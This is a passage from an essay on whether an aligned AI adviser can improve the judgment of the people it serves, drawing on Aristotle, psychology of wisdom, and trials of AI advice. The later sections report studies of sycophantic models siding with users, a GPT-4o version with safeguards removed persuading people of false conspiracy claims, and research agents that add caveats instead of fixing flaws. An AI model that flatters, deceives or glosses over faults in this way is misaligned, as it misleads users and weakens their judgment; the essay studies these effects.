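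The adviser can learn something about what the council wants by telling it the truth and seeing how it reacts, as Hume's friend might with the fruit. Suppose the adviser starts out thinking that the council is equally likely to want dry houses or quick sales. It expects a council that wants dry houses to change its plan 90 per cent of the time on hearing the true odds, and one that wants only sales to do so 20 per cent of the time. If the council changes its plan, the adviser should now think it 4.5 times as likely that the council wants dry houses as that it wants only sales. This test can't rule out the reversed explanation, which predicts the same reaction. The adviser has to reject that explanation, as everybody else does, because people are not like that.

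The adviser may not need to be certain what the council wants, either. If the council wants only money from the plots, raising the levee wastes the 20 units it costs. If the council wants dry houses, raising the levee gains it 70 units. Assuming these units are comparable, an adviser that counts only what the council wants should recommend raising the levee unless it is more than about 78 per cent sure that the council cares only about money.

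### Learning from what people have written

AI systems can learn about people from human writing as well as from human conduct. Much of that writing is about what people want and where they go wrong. Novels describe characters who buy something while angry and regret it, and official inquiries conclude that an engineer should have inspected a wall. A system that has learned from such writing has many examples of what people count as a mistake, and can use them to interpret the council.

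A sceptic could reply that writing is conduct too, and that all of it might be lies or confusion. A system that learns from writing must therefore assume that people mostly mean what they write. But every reader, including every member of the council, makes that assumption, so it is reasonable for an adviser to make it too. It is more worrying that people may claim more generous values than they act on. An adviser that had learned about councils from their mission statements might greatly overestimate how much this one cares about its neighbours.

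Human writing also contains many claims about what people ought to do. Some writers argue that a neighbour's loss counts as much as one's own, and others that a town should look after its own people first. A view isn't correct just because many people have defended it, so a system that has read all their arguments may still be in the position of Searle's anthropologist, who can report what others believe they ought to do. But the system can pass those arguments on, and a councillor who has never come across the case for treating neighbours equally might be convinced by it.

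This weakens step 4 of the argument for the conservation claim, according to which the system has only its principals' own standards to correct them by. A system trained on a wide range of texts can draw on many other standards. It may not be entitled to act on them against the council's wishes, but it can describe them if the council asks, just as it can describe what engineers in other towns know about levees.

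### Where facts run out

A council might have no false beliefs about the villages, no desire that the flooding would frustrate and no inconsistent opinions, and might reject every value premise that anyone proposes. If the is-ought gap holds, no adviser, human or AI, could use facts alone to show that its members had made a logical error, however intelligent the adviser was. The gap doesn't show how many such councils there are. For any other council, an argument that an aligned system can't improve the council's ends has to depend on what loyalty allows the system to say.

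The gap matters much less for means, because the council has already supplied the "ought" by wanting a prosperous town with dry houses. Once the adviser reports the true odds on the levee, the council can see that raising it is better by its own standard, and the adviser has added only facts. The council cares about the odds because of what it already wants, just as Hume's merchant cares about arithmetic because of what he wants.

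Even so, good planning sometimes needs an "ought" that nobody has supplied. When the odds that the levee will fail are themselves uncertain, no river gauge reading entails that the council ought or ought not to plan for the worst case. If the right amount of caution is part of reasoning well, and not just a matter of taste, then some of the judgment in choosing means also depends on values that the council may never have thought about.

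## Whether practical wisdom divides into ends and means

The ends-only reading assumes that an adviser could supply good judgment about ends without good judgment about means, or the reverse. Many philosophers and psychologists who study practical wisdom describe it as one ability that covers both, although the levee example makes the two look easy to separate.

### Aristotle on goals and cleverness

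In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle seems at first to support the ends-only reading. He says in Book III that people deliberate about what promotes their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor deliberates about how to heal a patient, not whether to. In Book VI he adds that virtue makes the goal right, while practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, makes right what leads to it. He thinks virtue comes largely from habits formed in youth. An adviser who met the councillors in middle age might then be too late to change their goals, but could still help them reach those goals.

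Aristotle also distinguishes phronesis from cleverness, which is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. Cleverness is admirable if the goal is good and villainous if it is bad. Phronesis includes something like cleverness, but he thinks nobody can have phronesis without being good, or be fully good without phronesis. So cleverness, unlike phronesis, separates neatly from good ends. Aristotle would not call an adviser wise if it used its knowledge of rivers to help the council flood the villages.

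This is partly a matter of words. Someone who prefers Aristotle's vocabulary can restate the ends-only reading as the view that an aligned AI system can add cleverness but not wisdom. The system's advice would keep the town's houses just as dry under either description. But Aristotle also thought that vice distorts how people see their situation. A council that doesn't care about the villages may never ask how the villagers will react, and so may not expect them to sue. Its bad ends have then led it into a mistake about means. A loyal adviser could correct that mistake by forecasting the lawsuit, even if it didn't care about the villagers either. So the adviser can still help despite the link Aristotle describes, though that link suggests that councils with bad ends need more help with means than one might expect.

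### What a thriving town would consist of

Aristotle's phrase for what people deliberate about is broader than the English word "means". It covers whatever is "towards" an end, whether that is a means to it, such as hiring a band for a good party, or a part of it, such as dancing. The philosopher David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975–76), argued on this basis that Aristotle left room for deliberation about ends. Someone who wants an interesting holiday can easily find out how to buy a ticket, but deciding what would count as interesting is harder. Aurel Kolnai had already argued, in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), that people who seem to be choosing means are often weighing one end against another, because the means would require giving up something else they care about.

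In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson developed specification into a fuller account of reasoning. A person specifies an end by adding detail about who, where, when or how, so that anything that satisfies the narrower version also satisfies the original. She has reason to accept the narrower version if it fits well with her other commitments. For example, "the town should thrive" might become "the town should thrive in a way that lets people who grow up here afford to stay".

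Suppose the flood plain has room for 200 houses, 20 of which young local families could afford, and the ridge has room for 90, 60 of which they could afford. The flood plain is better if thriving means having more residents, but the ridge is three times as good if thriving means that residents' children can stay. The adviser can't determine which of these the council should mean by learning more about the river or the housing market.

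Such facts can still affect what the council decides to mean. A council that hoped for both may learn that it can't have both, and only then ask which matters more. It learns what it wants partly by learning what it can get, so it can't settle its ends first and leave the rest to an expert.

A loyal adviser can help with this by proposing a version of thriving that nobody had thought of, or by showing what the council would have to give up for each version. If the council adopts the proposal and is later glad it did, the adviser has improved the council's judgment about what is worth wanting for its own sake. A defender of the conservation claim could reply that the council supplied the end and the adviser only filled in the details. But the word "thrive" rules out very little, so the details determine which houses get built.

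Specification might even protect the villages. "The town should thrive without flooding its neighbours" passes Richardson's first test, since any town that does this is a thriving town. "The town should thrive at its neighbours' expense" passes for the same reason, so the choice between them depends on the council's other commitments. A council that complained when its fields were flooded by a town upriver has a reason to prefer the first, but one that has never objected to anything similar may not. Specification therefore gives a loyal adviser more influence over ends than the ends-only reading suggests, but the adviser has to work from something the council already accepts.

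### What psychologists count as wisdom

Psychologists disagree about how much of wisdom concerns ends. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2025) compare several accounts in *Imagining and building wise machines*. In the Berlin model, wisdom is expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. A wise person on this model knows a lot about human nature, has good strategies for life's problems, and allows for context, uncertainty and differences in values. In Robert Sternberg's balance theory, knowledge and skill count as wisdom only when people use them for a particular end, the common good.

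In *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), Igor Grossmann and other researchers looked for what accounts of wisdom have in common. Their common wisdom model combines moral aspiration with metacognition. Moral aspiration includes balancing one's own interests with other people's, pursuing truth and caring about the common good. Metacognition includes considering several perspectives and recognising the limits of one's knowledge.

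Kristján Kristjánsson and others have developed a more Aristotelian model with four functions. *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?* (McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson, 2025) describes how these work together. A wise person notices what matters morally in a situation, keeps her emotions in line with her reasons, and decides what to do when virtues such as honesty and kindness conflict. Throughout, she relies on a "blueprint", a general idea of what a flourishing life involves, which doesn't have to be as elaborate as a philosopher's theory.

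| Account | Parts mainly about how to think or act | Parts mainly about ends |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin model | Knowledge of life, strategies, allowing for context and uncertainty | Little beyond recognising that values differ |
| Balance theory | Weighing the long term against the short, adapting to or changing one's surroundings | The common good, positive ethical values |
| Common wisdom model | Reflection, several perspectives, attention to context, awareness of one's limits | Balancing one's own and others' interests, truth, the common good |
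| Phronesis model | Regulating emotion, working out how virtues apply | The blueprint of a flourishing life |

The division in the table is rough. A person must already have some idea of what matters morally to notice it, so that function of phronesis belongs in both columns. Balancing interests is also hard to place because it can involve both a question about means, such as how much damage a higher levee would do downstream, and a question about ends, such as how much that damage should count.

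An AI system could therefore give a selfish council a good deal of wisdom in the Berlin sense, but it could not make the council wise in Sternberg's sense unless the council came to care about more than itself. People may disagree about the conservation claim partly because they have different accounts of wisdom in mind.

*Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Type of Contextual Integrative Thinking* (Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues, 2021) argues that phronesis explains better than the common model why people act on what they know. In phronesis, moral aspirations and emotions both shape a decision and motivate it. If this is right, ends also affect whether people act on advice. A council that cared only a little about its residents' safety might agree with everything in an adviser's report and still not act on it.

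### Tests of the phronesis model

Catherine Darnell and colleagues tested the four functions in *A multifunction approach to assessing Aristotelian phronesis*. They measured how well people identified the virtues relevant to a situation, which actions they chose, and how they justified those choices. They assessed the blueprint through moral identity, and emotion regulation through empathy and perspective-taking. A statistical model with one general factor behind all four functions fitted the data well for both adults and adolescents in the UK. People who scored higher on this factor also scored higher on helpful behaviour.

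The researchers included moral identity and empathy in the measure, so its link with helpfulness is no evidence that skill with means brings good ends.

The factor also describes differences between people, and one person can be strong in one ability and weak in another even if the two tend to go together. Suppose that skill in planning and goodness of ends both followed a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. A third of the people who were above average at planning would then have below-average ends. We could infer even less from the correlation about a machine, which doesn't acquire its abilities by growing up in a family.

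McLoughlin and colleagues later ran a much larger test, with about 4,000 participants according to the Jubilee Centre's *New Short Phronesis Measure*. They used nationally representative samples from the UK and the US and derived the number of components from the data. They found ten rather than four, and confirmed this in two further samples. Scores were fairly stable over two months and predicted how well people were flourishing at the end. Phronesis improved prediction of outcomes such as flourishing and moral disengagement by an average of 13.7 per cent over a rival questionnaire about moral values. The ten components were connected, and moral deliberation and the kind of person someone aspires to be were among the most central.

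The philosopher Christian Miller doubts that practical wisdom is a single trait that could be measured. In *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom*, he uses the virtue of honesty to raise three concerns about the standard model, in which one trait performs several functions for all the virtues. He also criticises two alternatives, and ends by taking seriously the possibility that no such trait exists. *Phronesis as moral decathlon* defends phronesis (practical wisdom) against Miller and others who think simpler and better-understood abilities could perform its functions.

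If Miller is right that several abilities are involved, the ends-only reading may be easier to defend, because an adviser might supply the abilities a councillor lacks, such as foresight, and leave the rest to her. But the abilities might not divide into some for ends and others for means. Deciding between honesty and kindness, for example, would still involve both ends and means.

*Wisdom in the digital age* reports that the psychologist Daniel Lapsley doubts that one measure could capture phronesis, and that he points out that moral identity can have a dark side. A councillor who sees herself above all as her town's protector may neglect the villages for that reason. She could score highly on a test of how much morality matters to her without having good ends. The tests may therefore measure how firmly people hold their ends more than how good those ends are.

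### Being wiser about other people's problems

People may also have more wisdom than they use. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon’s Paradox*, tested whether people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. They named the pattern after King Solomon, who gave excellent advice but managed his own life badly.

In their first experiment, 104 students in relationships imagined either that their partner had slept with a close friend of theirs or that the same thing had happened to their best friend. They then answered questions about how much more they needed to know, how important compromise was, and whether they had considered other people's perspectives. They also listed ways things might turn out. Those who imagined it happening to their best friend scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher. If scores followed a bell curve, a random student from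 that group would outscore a random student from the other about 79 per cent of the time.

The second experiment, with 120 students, also tested a way to create distance from the problem. Some students thought about it using "I" and "me", while others used names and asked questions such as "Why is she feeling this way?" Students who thought about their own problem in the third person reasoned more wisely than those who used "I", and about as wisely as those thinking about a friend's problem.

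A third experiment, with 469 adults and a story about betrayal, gave similar results for people aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80. The older group was no wiser about these problems. Distance helped again, but people thinking about somebody else may still have had a small advantage (*p* = 0.071), so the evidence that distance helps is stronger than the evidence that it completely removes the difference.

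The difference is probably smaller than the first experiment suggested. *Do bystanders always see more than the players?* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2023) combined 20 results from six publications and found an average difference of 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.42. At that size, the person thinking about someone else's problem would score higher about 59 per cent of the time. The average was 0.48 in samples of under 100 people and 0.22 in larger ones. This could mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, but Lin and colleagues did not test for publication bias because they had so few studies.

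These experiments were partly about ends, because the questions measured a preference for compromise along with good thinking. One statement in the second experiment was that a person should generally put the well-being of the relationship above her own interests. A woman who thought an unfaithful partner deserved no such sacrifice would get a lower score, even if she had reasoned clearly.

Distance also seems to affect what people are willing to do. In *Boosting wisdom* (2012), Kross and Grossmann asked people to think about what would happen if their candidate lost the 2008 US presidential election. Those who took a distanced perspective showed more humility and were more willing to join a bipartisan group. Stepping back may have reminded them that they already cared about cooperation, or it may have made them care more about the country and less about their party. The experiment doesn't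 show which happened, and the participants themselves might not have been able to tell.

### Wisdom as a fixed stock

If people reason more wisely after changing a pronoun, the wisdom they show is not fixed, although the word "conservation" suggests a fixed amount, like energy in a closed system. An adviser might improve the council's judgment by asking what it would recommend to another town with the same river and the same plan.

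These were short exercises about imagined events, so the improvement might have disappeared without prompts to step back. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) examined whether practice would carry over to new problems. In their first study, 149 people in Canada kept a diary for four weeks about each day's most important social event. One group wrote in the first person and the other in the third, so someone called Chris would write "Chris thinks". Before and after the four weeks, everyone wrote about a recent conflict without being told which pronouns to use. Raters who did not know who had received the training scored these accounts for humility, attention to other perspectives and other signs of wise reasoning.

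Only the third-person group improved, but the two groups' final scores were not significantly different (*p* = 0.320). The third-person group seems to have started slightly behind, so some of its improvement may have been catching up.

A second study gives better evidence. It had 406 participants in the US and Canada, lasted a week, and included a third group with no instructions about pronouns. All three groups improved, but the third-person group improved about twice as much as the others and finished significantly ahead of both (*p* = 0.045 for each comparison). The difference was small, and the raters scored what people wrote about their conflicts, not whether they resolved them.

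A defender of the conservation claim could say the diary added no wisdom and only helped people use what they had. This may be true of a single change of pronoun, but it is less convincing for a lasting habit of stepping back, which seems to be part of being wise. And what happens to the town depends on the judgment the councillors use, not on how much they have but leave unused.

An adviser could also lead people to use less of their wisdom. If it kept reminding a councillor that her own street was at risk, she might think less about everyone else. Trials with AI advisers can test how large these effects are. The experiments on distance involved individuals and mostly concerned their relationships, so they give only indirect evidence about a council choosing where to build. The council also couldn't learn how likely its levee is to fail by changing its perspective.

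A small change in perspective could change a close decision. In the earlier example, imagining another town's dilemma might raise the weight the council gives to downstream damage from 0.08 to 0.12, just above the 0.1 threshold for preferring the ridge. The council would then change its plan without learning a new fact or adopting a new principle. It would be hard to say whether the adviser had improved the council's ends or its reasoning about them.

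### Wise machines and undefined values

Johnson and colleagues base their case for wise AI mainly on metacognition. They think people need wisdom for problems that calculation cannot solve, for instance because the values at stake have no common scale, the situation is unprecedented, or the decision may change what people want. The council's choice has all three features to some degree, especially if living on the ridge would change what the residents value about their town.

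People deal with such problems using what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb (avoid the worst case, for example) and stories about how events might unfold. But a strategy needs the right information, two good strategies can conflict, and a strategy that usually works can fail when conditions change. People therefore use metacognition to find the missing information, choose between strategies and check whether the result makes sense. In one of the paper's examples, a leading cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She has to choose between trusting her own judgment and trusting somebody better informed.

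An adviser with good metacognition might notice that all its evidence about the levee came from small floods. It could ask for a survey, compare a cautious way of deciding with a less cautious one, and be suspicious if its final plan looked absurd. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems were still poor at this and often invented answers instead of admitting ignorance. They expect better metacognition to make systems more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer. If they are right, AI could add a great deal of wisdom about means.

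They also have a more ambitious reason to concentrate on metacognition. They would align AI with good strategies rather than with today's values, because people disagree about values, and values have changed so much, even in recent history, that aligning AI with current ones might stop them from improving. For example, a system might hold back from an action that risks harm according to any of several conflicting norms. Metacognition would help it find out what those norms were and avoid being overconfident about them.

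As the commenter on Leong's summary objected, this leaves the values themselves undefined. Two of the paper's examples show the difficulty. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost and works out what might have gone wrong. This is good planning, but it would work equally well for a candidate who intended to abolish elections. Aristotle might well have called Ron clever. Willa, whose children are fighting about money, persuades them to put their relationship first. Her advice looks wise in a fuller sense, but it depends on her belief that the relationship matters more than the money, and metacognition alone did not give her that belief.

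The strategy of holding back has the same problem. The system will not raise the levee if its list includes the villagers' norms, but it may if the list includes only the townspeople's. Putting everybody's norms on the list would not solve this, because nearly every plan harms somebody by some standard. Houses on the ridge might spoil a view, and building nothing would leave families without homes. The system has to decide which harms are serious enough to count, and that decision requires a judgment about ends.

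Johnson and colleagues could reply that good methods do influence ends to some extent. A system that actively sought other perspectives would talk to the villagers, and a council that kept hearing from them might find it harder to stay indifferent. The paper also gives institutions such as governments and markets a role in reconciling different values, and calls for values to keep changing through reflection. But a system can seek a perspective without giving it weight, as a general may carefully study his enemy's point of view in order to defeat him.

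The paper also raises the possibility that people would leave their metacognition to wise machines and become less wise themselves. A council might stop noticing the limits of its own knowledge because the adviser always did so for it. It could then make better decisions for years while becoming worse at recognising bad advice.

Another approach is to name an end and let people decide what it involves. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want developers to build AI systems that support human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. They would let users and communities decide what flourishing means for them, so that the systems do not impose one idea of a good life. A person could, for example, authorise a system to hold her to her long-term goals when she is tempted to ignore them.

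A loyal adviser could give the council this help with specification. But the town and the villages are separate communities, and each might decide that flourishing meant staying dry. Laukkonen and colleagues favour many centres of oversight instead of one, which might give the villages their own adviser. That adviser could warn the council that the villages would go to court. The council might then leave the levee alone, even though no councillor cared about the villages any more than before.

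## What trials of AI advice show

An ideal test of the conservation claim would give AI advisers to a random half of the councils on a river, then track for a few decades which towns flooded and what happened to the people downstream. Researchers have run smaller and much quicker trials, whose participants include schoolchildren, small-business owners, people who have quarrelled with someone and people who believe in conspiracy theories.

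These trials still bear on the broad reading, on which an aligned system cannot add practical wisdom. If people with poor judgment sometimes do better because of AI advice, that claim is too strong. But how much this shows depends on what those people lacked. A council may lack knowledge of its levee, a good strategy, the judgment to use advice, or decent ends, and an adviser that supplies one of these may not supply the others. The trials also did not establish that the systems were aligned in Christiano's sense, and in some trials the researchers told the system to flatter or mislead people.

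### Knowledge with and without the assistant

In one trial, 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned to program, some with help from OpenAI's AI coding system, Codex. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of such trials, reports that Codex raised performance during the sessions by 1.67 standard deviations. On a test immediately afterwards, taken without Codex, its users scored 61.3 per cent and the others 62.9 per cent. A week later, the Codex group may have been somewhat better at modifying code, but the evidence was marginal. In another trial from the review, students with access to AI attempted fewer practice questions and did no better than the others on an exam taken without AI.

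Whether this counts against the broad reading depends on whose performance matters. The beginners wrote much better programs while they had Codex, and a levee protects a town just as well if the council needed an adviser to plan it. But the council may need some knowledge of its own to notice when the adviser is wrong, and these trials give little reason to think it would gain that knowledge by using the adviser.

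Some people also get much more out of an assistant than others do. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked people similar to early-career office workers to teach themselves a technical subject with either ordinary materials or a language model. The model helped on average, but people skilled at drawing useful answers out of it, filtering them and checking them gained a great deal, while those with little of this skill gained almost nothing or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained.

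This supports the argument from uptake, but in a weaker form than Machiavelli's. The participants who gained most needed a more general skill rather than prior knowledge of the subject, and a council could perhaps learn that skill or hire someone who has it. Anand and Idan also gave some participants maps of how the ideas in the subject fitted together, which made the results less unequal. This suggests that the way people receive help can partly make up for differences in skill, though results can become less unequal without the weakest participants improving.

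### Business advice in Kenya

In an early trial that remains the best-known test of AI advice on strategy, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*) studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and gave a random group of them a business assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. (The HBS AI Institute at Harvard later gave the number as over 300.) They measured revenue and profit, which are a harder test of advice than raters' judgments.

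The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no statistically significant effect on average. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15 per cent. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 2.5 per cent, which is hard to detect in small businesses' accounts.

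The two groups differed in which advice they acted on, though they seemed to ask the assistant similar questions and get similar advice. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the field, the stronger performers were more likely to use advice specific to their business, while the weaker ones tended to follow generic recommendations. For example, a shop with thin margins could easily lose money by following the common advice to cut prices.

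The earlier model of uptake assumed that a council that failed to recognise good advice would carry on as before. The Kenyan trial suggests that it might instead act on the wrong advice. Suppose that a suitable suggestion raises profit by 15 per cent and an unsuitable one lowers it by 10 per cent. An owner who picks a suitable one with probability *s* can expect a change, in per cent, of

15*s* − 10(1 − *s*) = 25*s* − 10.

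This is positive only if *s* is above 0.4. If one suggestion in five suits the business, an owner who chooses at random loses 5 per cent on average, while one who chooses well four times out of five gains 10 per cent.

This trial supports the broad reading more than any of the others do, because people with weaker judgment got similar advice and ended up worse off. But an adviser that knew each owner's accounts might have helped them, by offering only the suggestion that fitted or by warning against the price cut. The possible gain among strong performers also counts against the broad reading, since even a good shopkeeper has something to learn about running a shop. But that gain is uncertain, and the trial used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

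People might also become better at business by practising with AI. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports a trial in which students who practised with a system called Vantage scored 67.6 per cent on their final business plans, against 60.5 per cent for those who did not. The comparison covered only 52 students, 16 of them in the control group, and the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). The scores were also for plans, so the students might still have run their businesses badly. If the effect is real, though, it is the kind of improvement that the broad reading rules out.

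### Agents that did not use good criticism

An adviser can help with strategy only if it has good strategic judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, have such judgment in scientific research. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission.

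They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had the technical skill they needed. Nine of eleven colleagues had predicted, before seeing the results, that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but the agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

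The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly added caveats and made smaller claims instead of fixing the faults, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer.

The people who set the questions had good research judgment, so the agents' poor judgment did not come from them. The study therefore gives little support to the broad reading, which is about what principals lack. It does show that a system with great technical ability may have little strategic wisdom to add. The reviewers judged only two papers, knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. A further run of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, so the result may soon be out of date.

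The reviews were better than the papers, so a council might get more from AI by asking it to criticise a plan than to write one. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

### Asking for advice and following it

A council that doesn't know what matters about its levee may not know what to tell its adviser. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a study led by Andrew Bean in which language models that did well on standard tests did worse when real people used them. Users often didn't know what information to provide, and they struggled to tell good information from bad when the answers contained both.

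A system can help with the first of these problems by asking the user questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial, offered to 5,960 US adults, that compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of a system that takes people through the steps of preparing for a medical appointment. People who used the structured versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. They answered a survey right after the conversation, so the trial does not show that they asked better questions or got better care. It does suggest that the chance of asking the right question, *a* in the earlier model, depends partly on the adviser.

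Getting people to act on advice may be easier than Machiavelli expected. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Some spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter, such as their health, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 75 per cent of these reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about this two weeks later, and 60 per cent had followed the advice even when the problem was severe and the stakes were high. The advice did not improve their well-being.

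So the main obstacle in this trial was not that people ignored the advice. The advice may not have been very good, or two weeks may be too short for good advice to make anyone happier. Either way, a council that did whatever its adviser suggested would not necessarily be using good judgment, so a high rate of compliance is a poor measure of how well people use advice.

Some evidence suggests that people are choosier than this. *Tailored to you* (2026) mentions an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI gave bad reasons for it. This counts against the idea that people who need advice cannot judge it at all. But people can sometimes tell how good a reason is from the advice itself, whereas a false claim about a levee may look exactly like a true one.

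### Facts and conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories seem a hard test of whether people will accept what an AI tells them, because many psychologists have thought that such beliefs meet needs that evidence doesn't address. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with an AI system substantially reduced these beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) replicated the result in two experiments with 2,193 US adults and tried to find out why. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. They rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI system that argued against it.

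In the second experiment, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the system about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. In the first experiment, the usual conversation lowered confidence by 10.9 points, compared with 3.8 points when the researchers told the system to persuade people without facts or reasoned argument. Other changes seemed to matter less. The effect persisted when participants knew the system would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, and when the replies were half as long, although the experiment could have missed moderate differences. A single message that answered the participant's own reasons produced about 79 per cent of the effect.

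These results count against the broad reading. The participants had already misjudged the evidence on their chosen subject, but they still responded to better evidence when they saw it. In data from this study and the earlier ones, even people with fairly low trust in AI moved by about 11 points.

But most participants did not abandon the theory. In the second experiment, 23 per cent of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it. The main comparison measured belief straight after the conversation, and most of the evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Giving up one false belief may also not make a person any better at avoiding others.

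### Flattery

An adviser can also make people's judgment worse by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models for this habit, called sycophancy, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

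Three experiments with 2,405 people tested how this flattery affects users. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with either a flattering or a more candid model. Compared with those who used the candid model, people who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. In the experiments with imaginary disputes, flattery affected people's judgment about as much whether they thought the reply came from a person or a machine.

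In an exploratory analysis in a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the flattering model mentioned the other person less and was less likely to bring up that person's point of view. If this explains the effect, flattery does the opposite of the distancing exercises that helped people reason more wisely about their own problems.

The experiments measured intentions, so we don't know who actually apologised. They also compared one kind of AI with another and had no group without advice, so we can't tell whether the flattering model made people more stubborn, the candid one made them more reasonable, or both.

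People's preference for the flattering model gives some support to the broad reading, because it adds to the earlier worry about training systems on people's ratings. But the participants in the two groups were equally likely to be wise or foolish at the start, and they ended up with different views of their own behaviour because they had different advisers. Their own wisdom therefore did not determine the result. A developer willing to accept lower ratings could choose the candid model.

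### Why ratings and changed minds are not enough

How highly people rate an adviser and how many of them it persuades are not good measures of its wisdom, and *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an AI system that argued for or against it. Another AI system fact-checked the theories and rated 91 per cent of them false.

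In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. The second used the standard model, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The last column below comes from this calculation. If an adviser argues for the truth with probability *t*, and moves people *d* points towards the truth when it does and *b* points away when it argues against it, people end up nearer the truth on average only if *t* is above *b*/(*b* + *d*).

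| Version of GPT-4o | Change when arguing against the theory | Change when arguing for it | False claims when arguing for it | Break-even value of *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% | 0.53 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% | 0.48 |
| Told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% | 0.29 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the system was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. A large change of mind therefore mainly showed which side the system had taken. People also rated the misleading system's arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. A council that chose its adviser by these ratings would have chosen the misleading system.

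In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them whether GPT-4 or a human had written them. This prevents people from marking an evaluation down because a machine wrote it. But a rater with bad moral views may still prefer bad advice, as Nguyen's argument about moral experts suggests.

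The truth had some advantages in the conspiracy experiments. In the first, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the system argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people who had been misled ended up about 6 points below where they had started. Instructing the system to be accurate removed most of the misleading effect. So people had some protection, but they depended a good deal on the honesty of whoever wrote the instructions. An aligned adviser would presumably not try to deceive its principal, so this is less of a problem for the council than for people talking to someone else's system.

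*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when people discussed politics. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, elite debaters moved people's views on ten UK policy questions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while AI systems moved them by about 13. The debaters included four world champions, who had researched the questions in advance and could win up to £1,000.

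The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied or made things up.

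This is good evidence for the broad reading's claim about recognising good advice. A councillor who hears 37 claims about a river in 15 minutes cannot check many of them, and might mistake the number of arguments for the strength of the case. An outside agency could check the claims for her, just as it could check an adviser's record. The effects also faded. Among the people who answered a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

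### Whether anyone's ends improved

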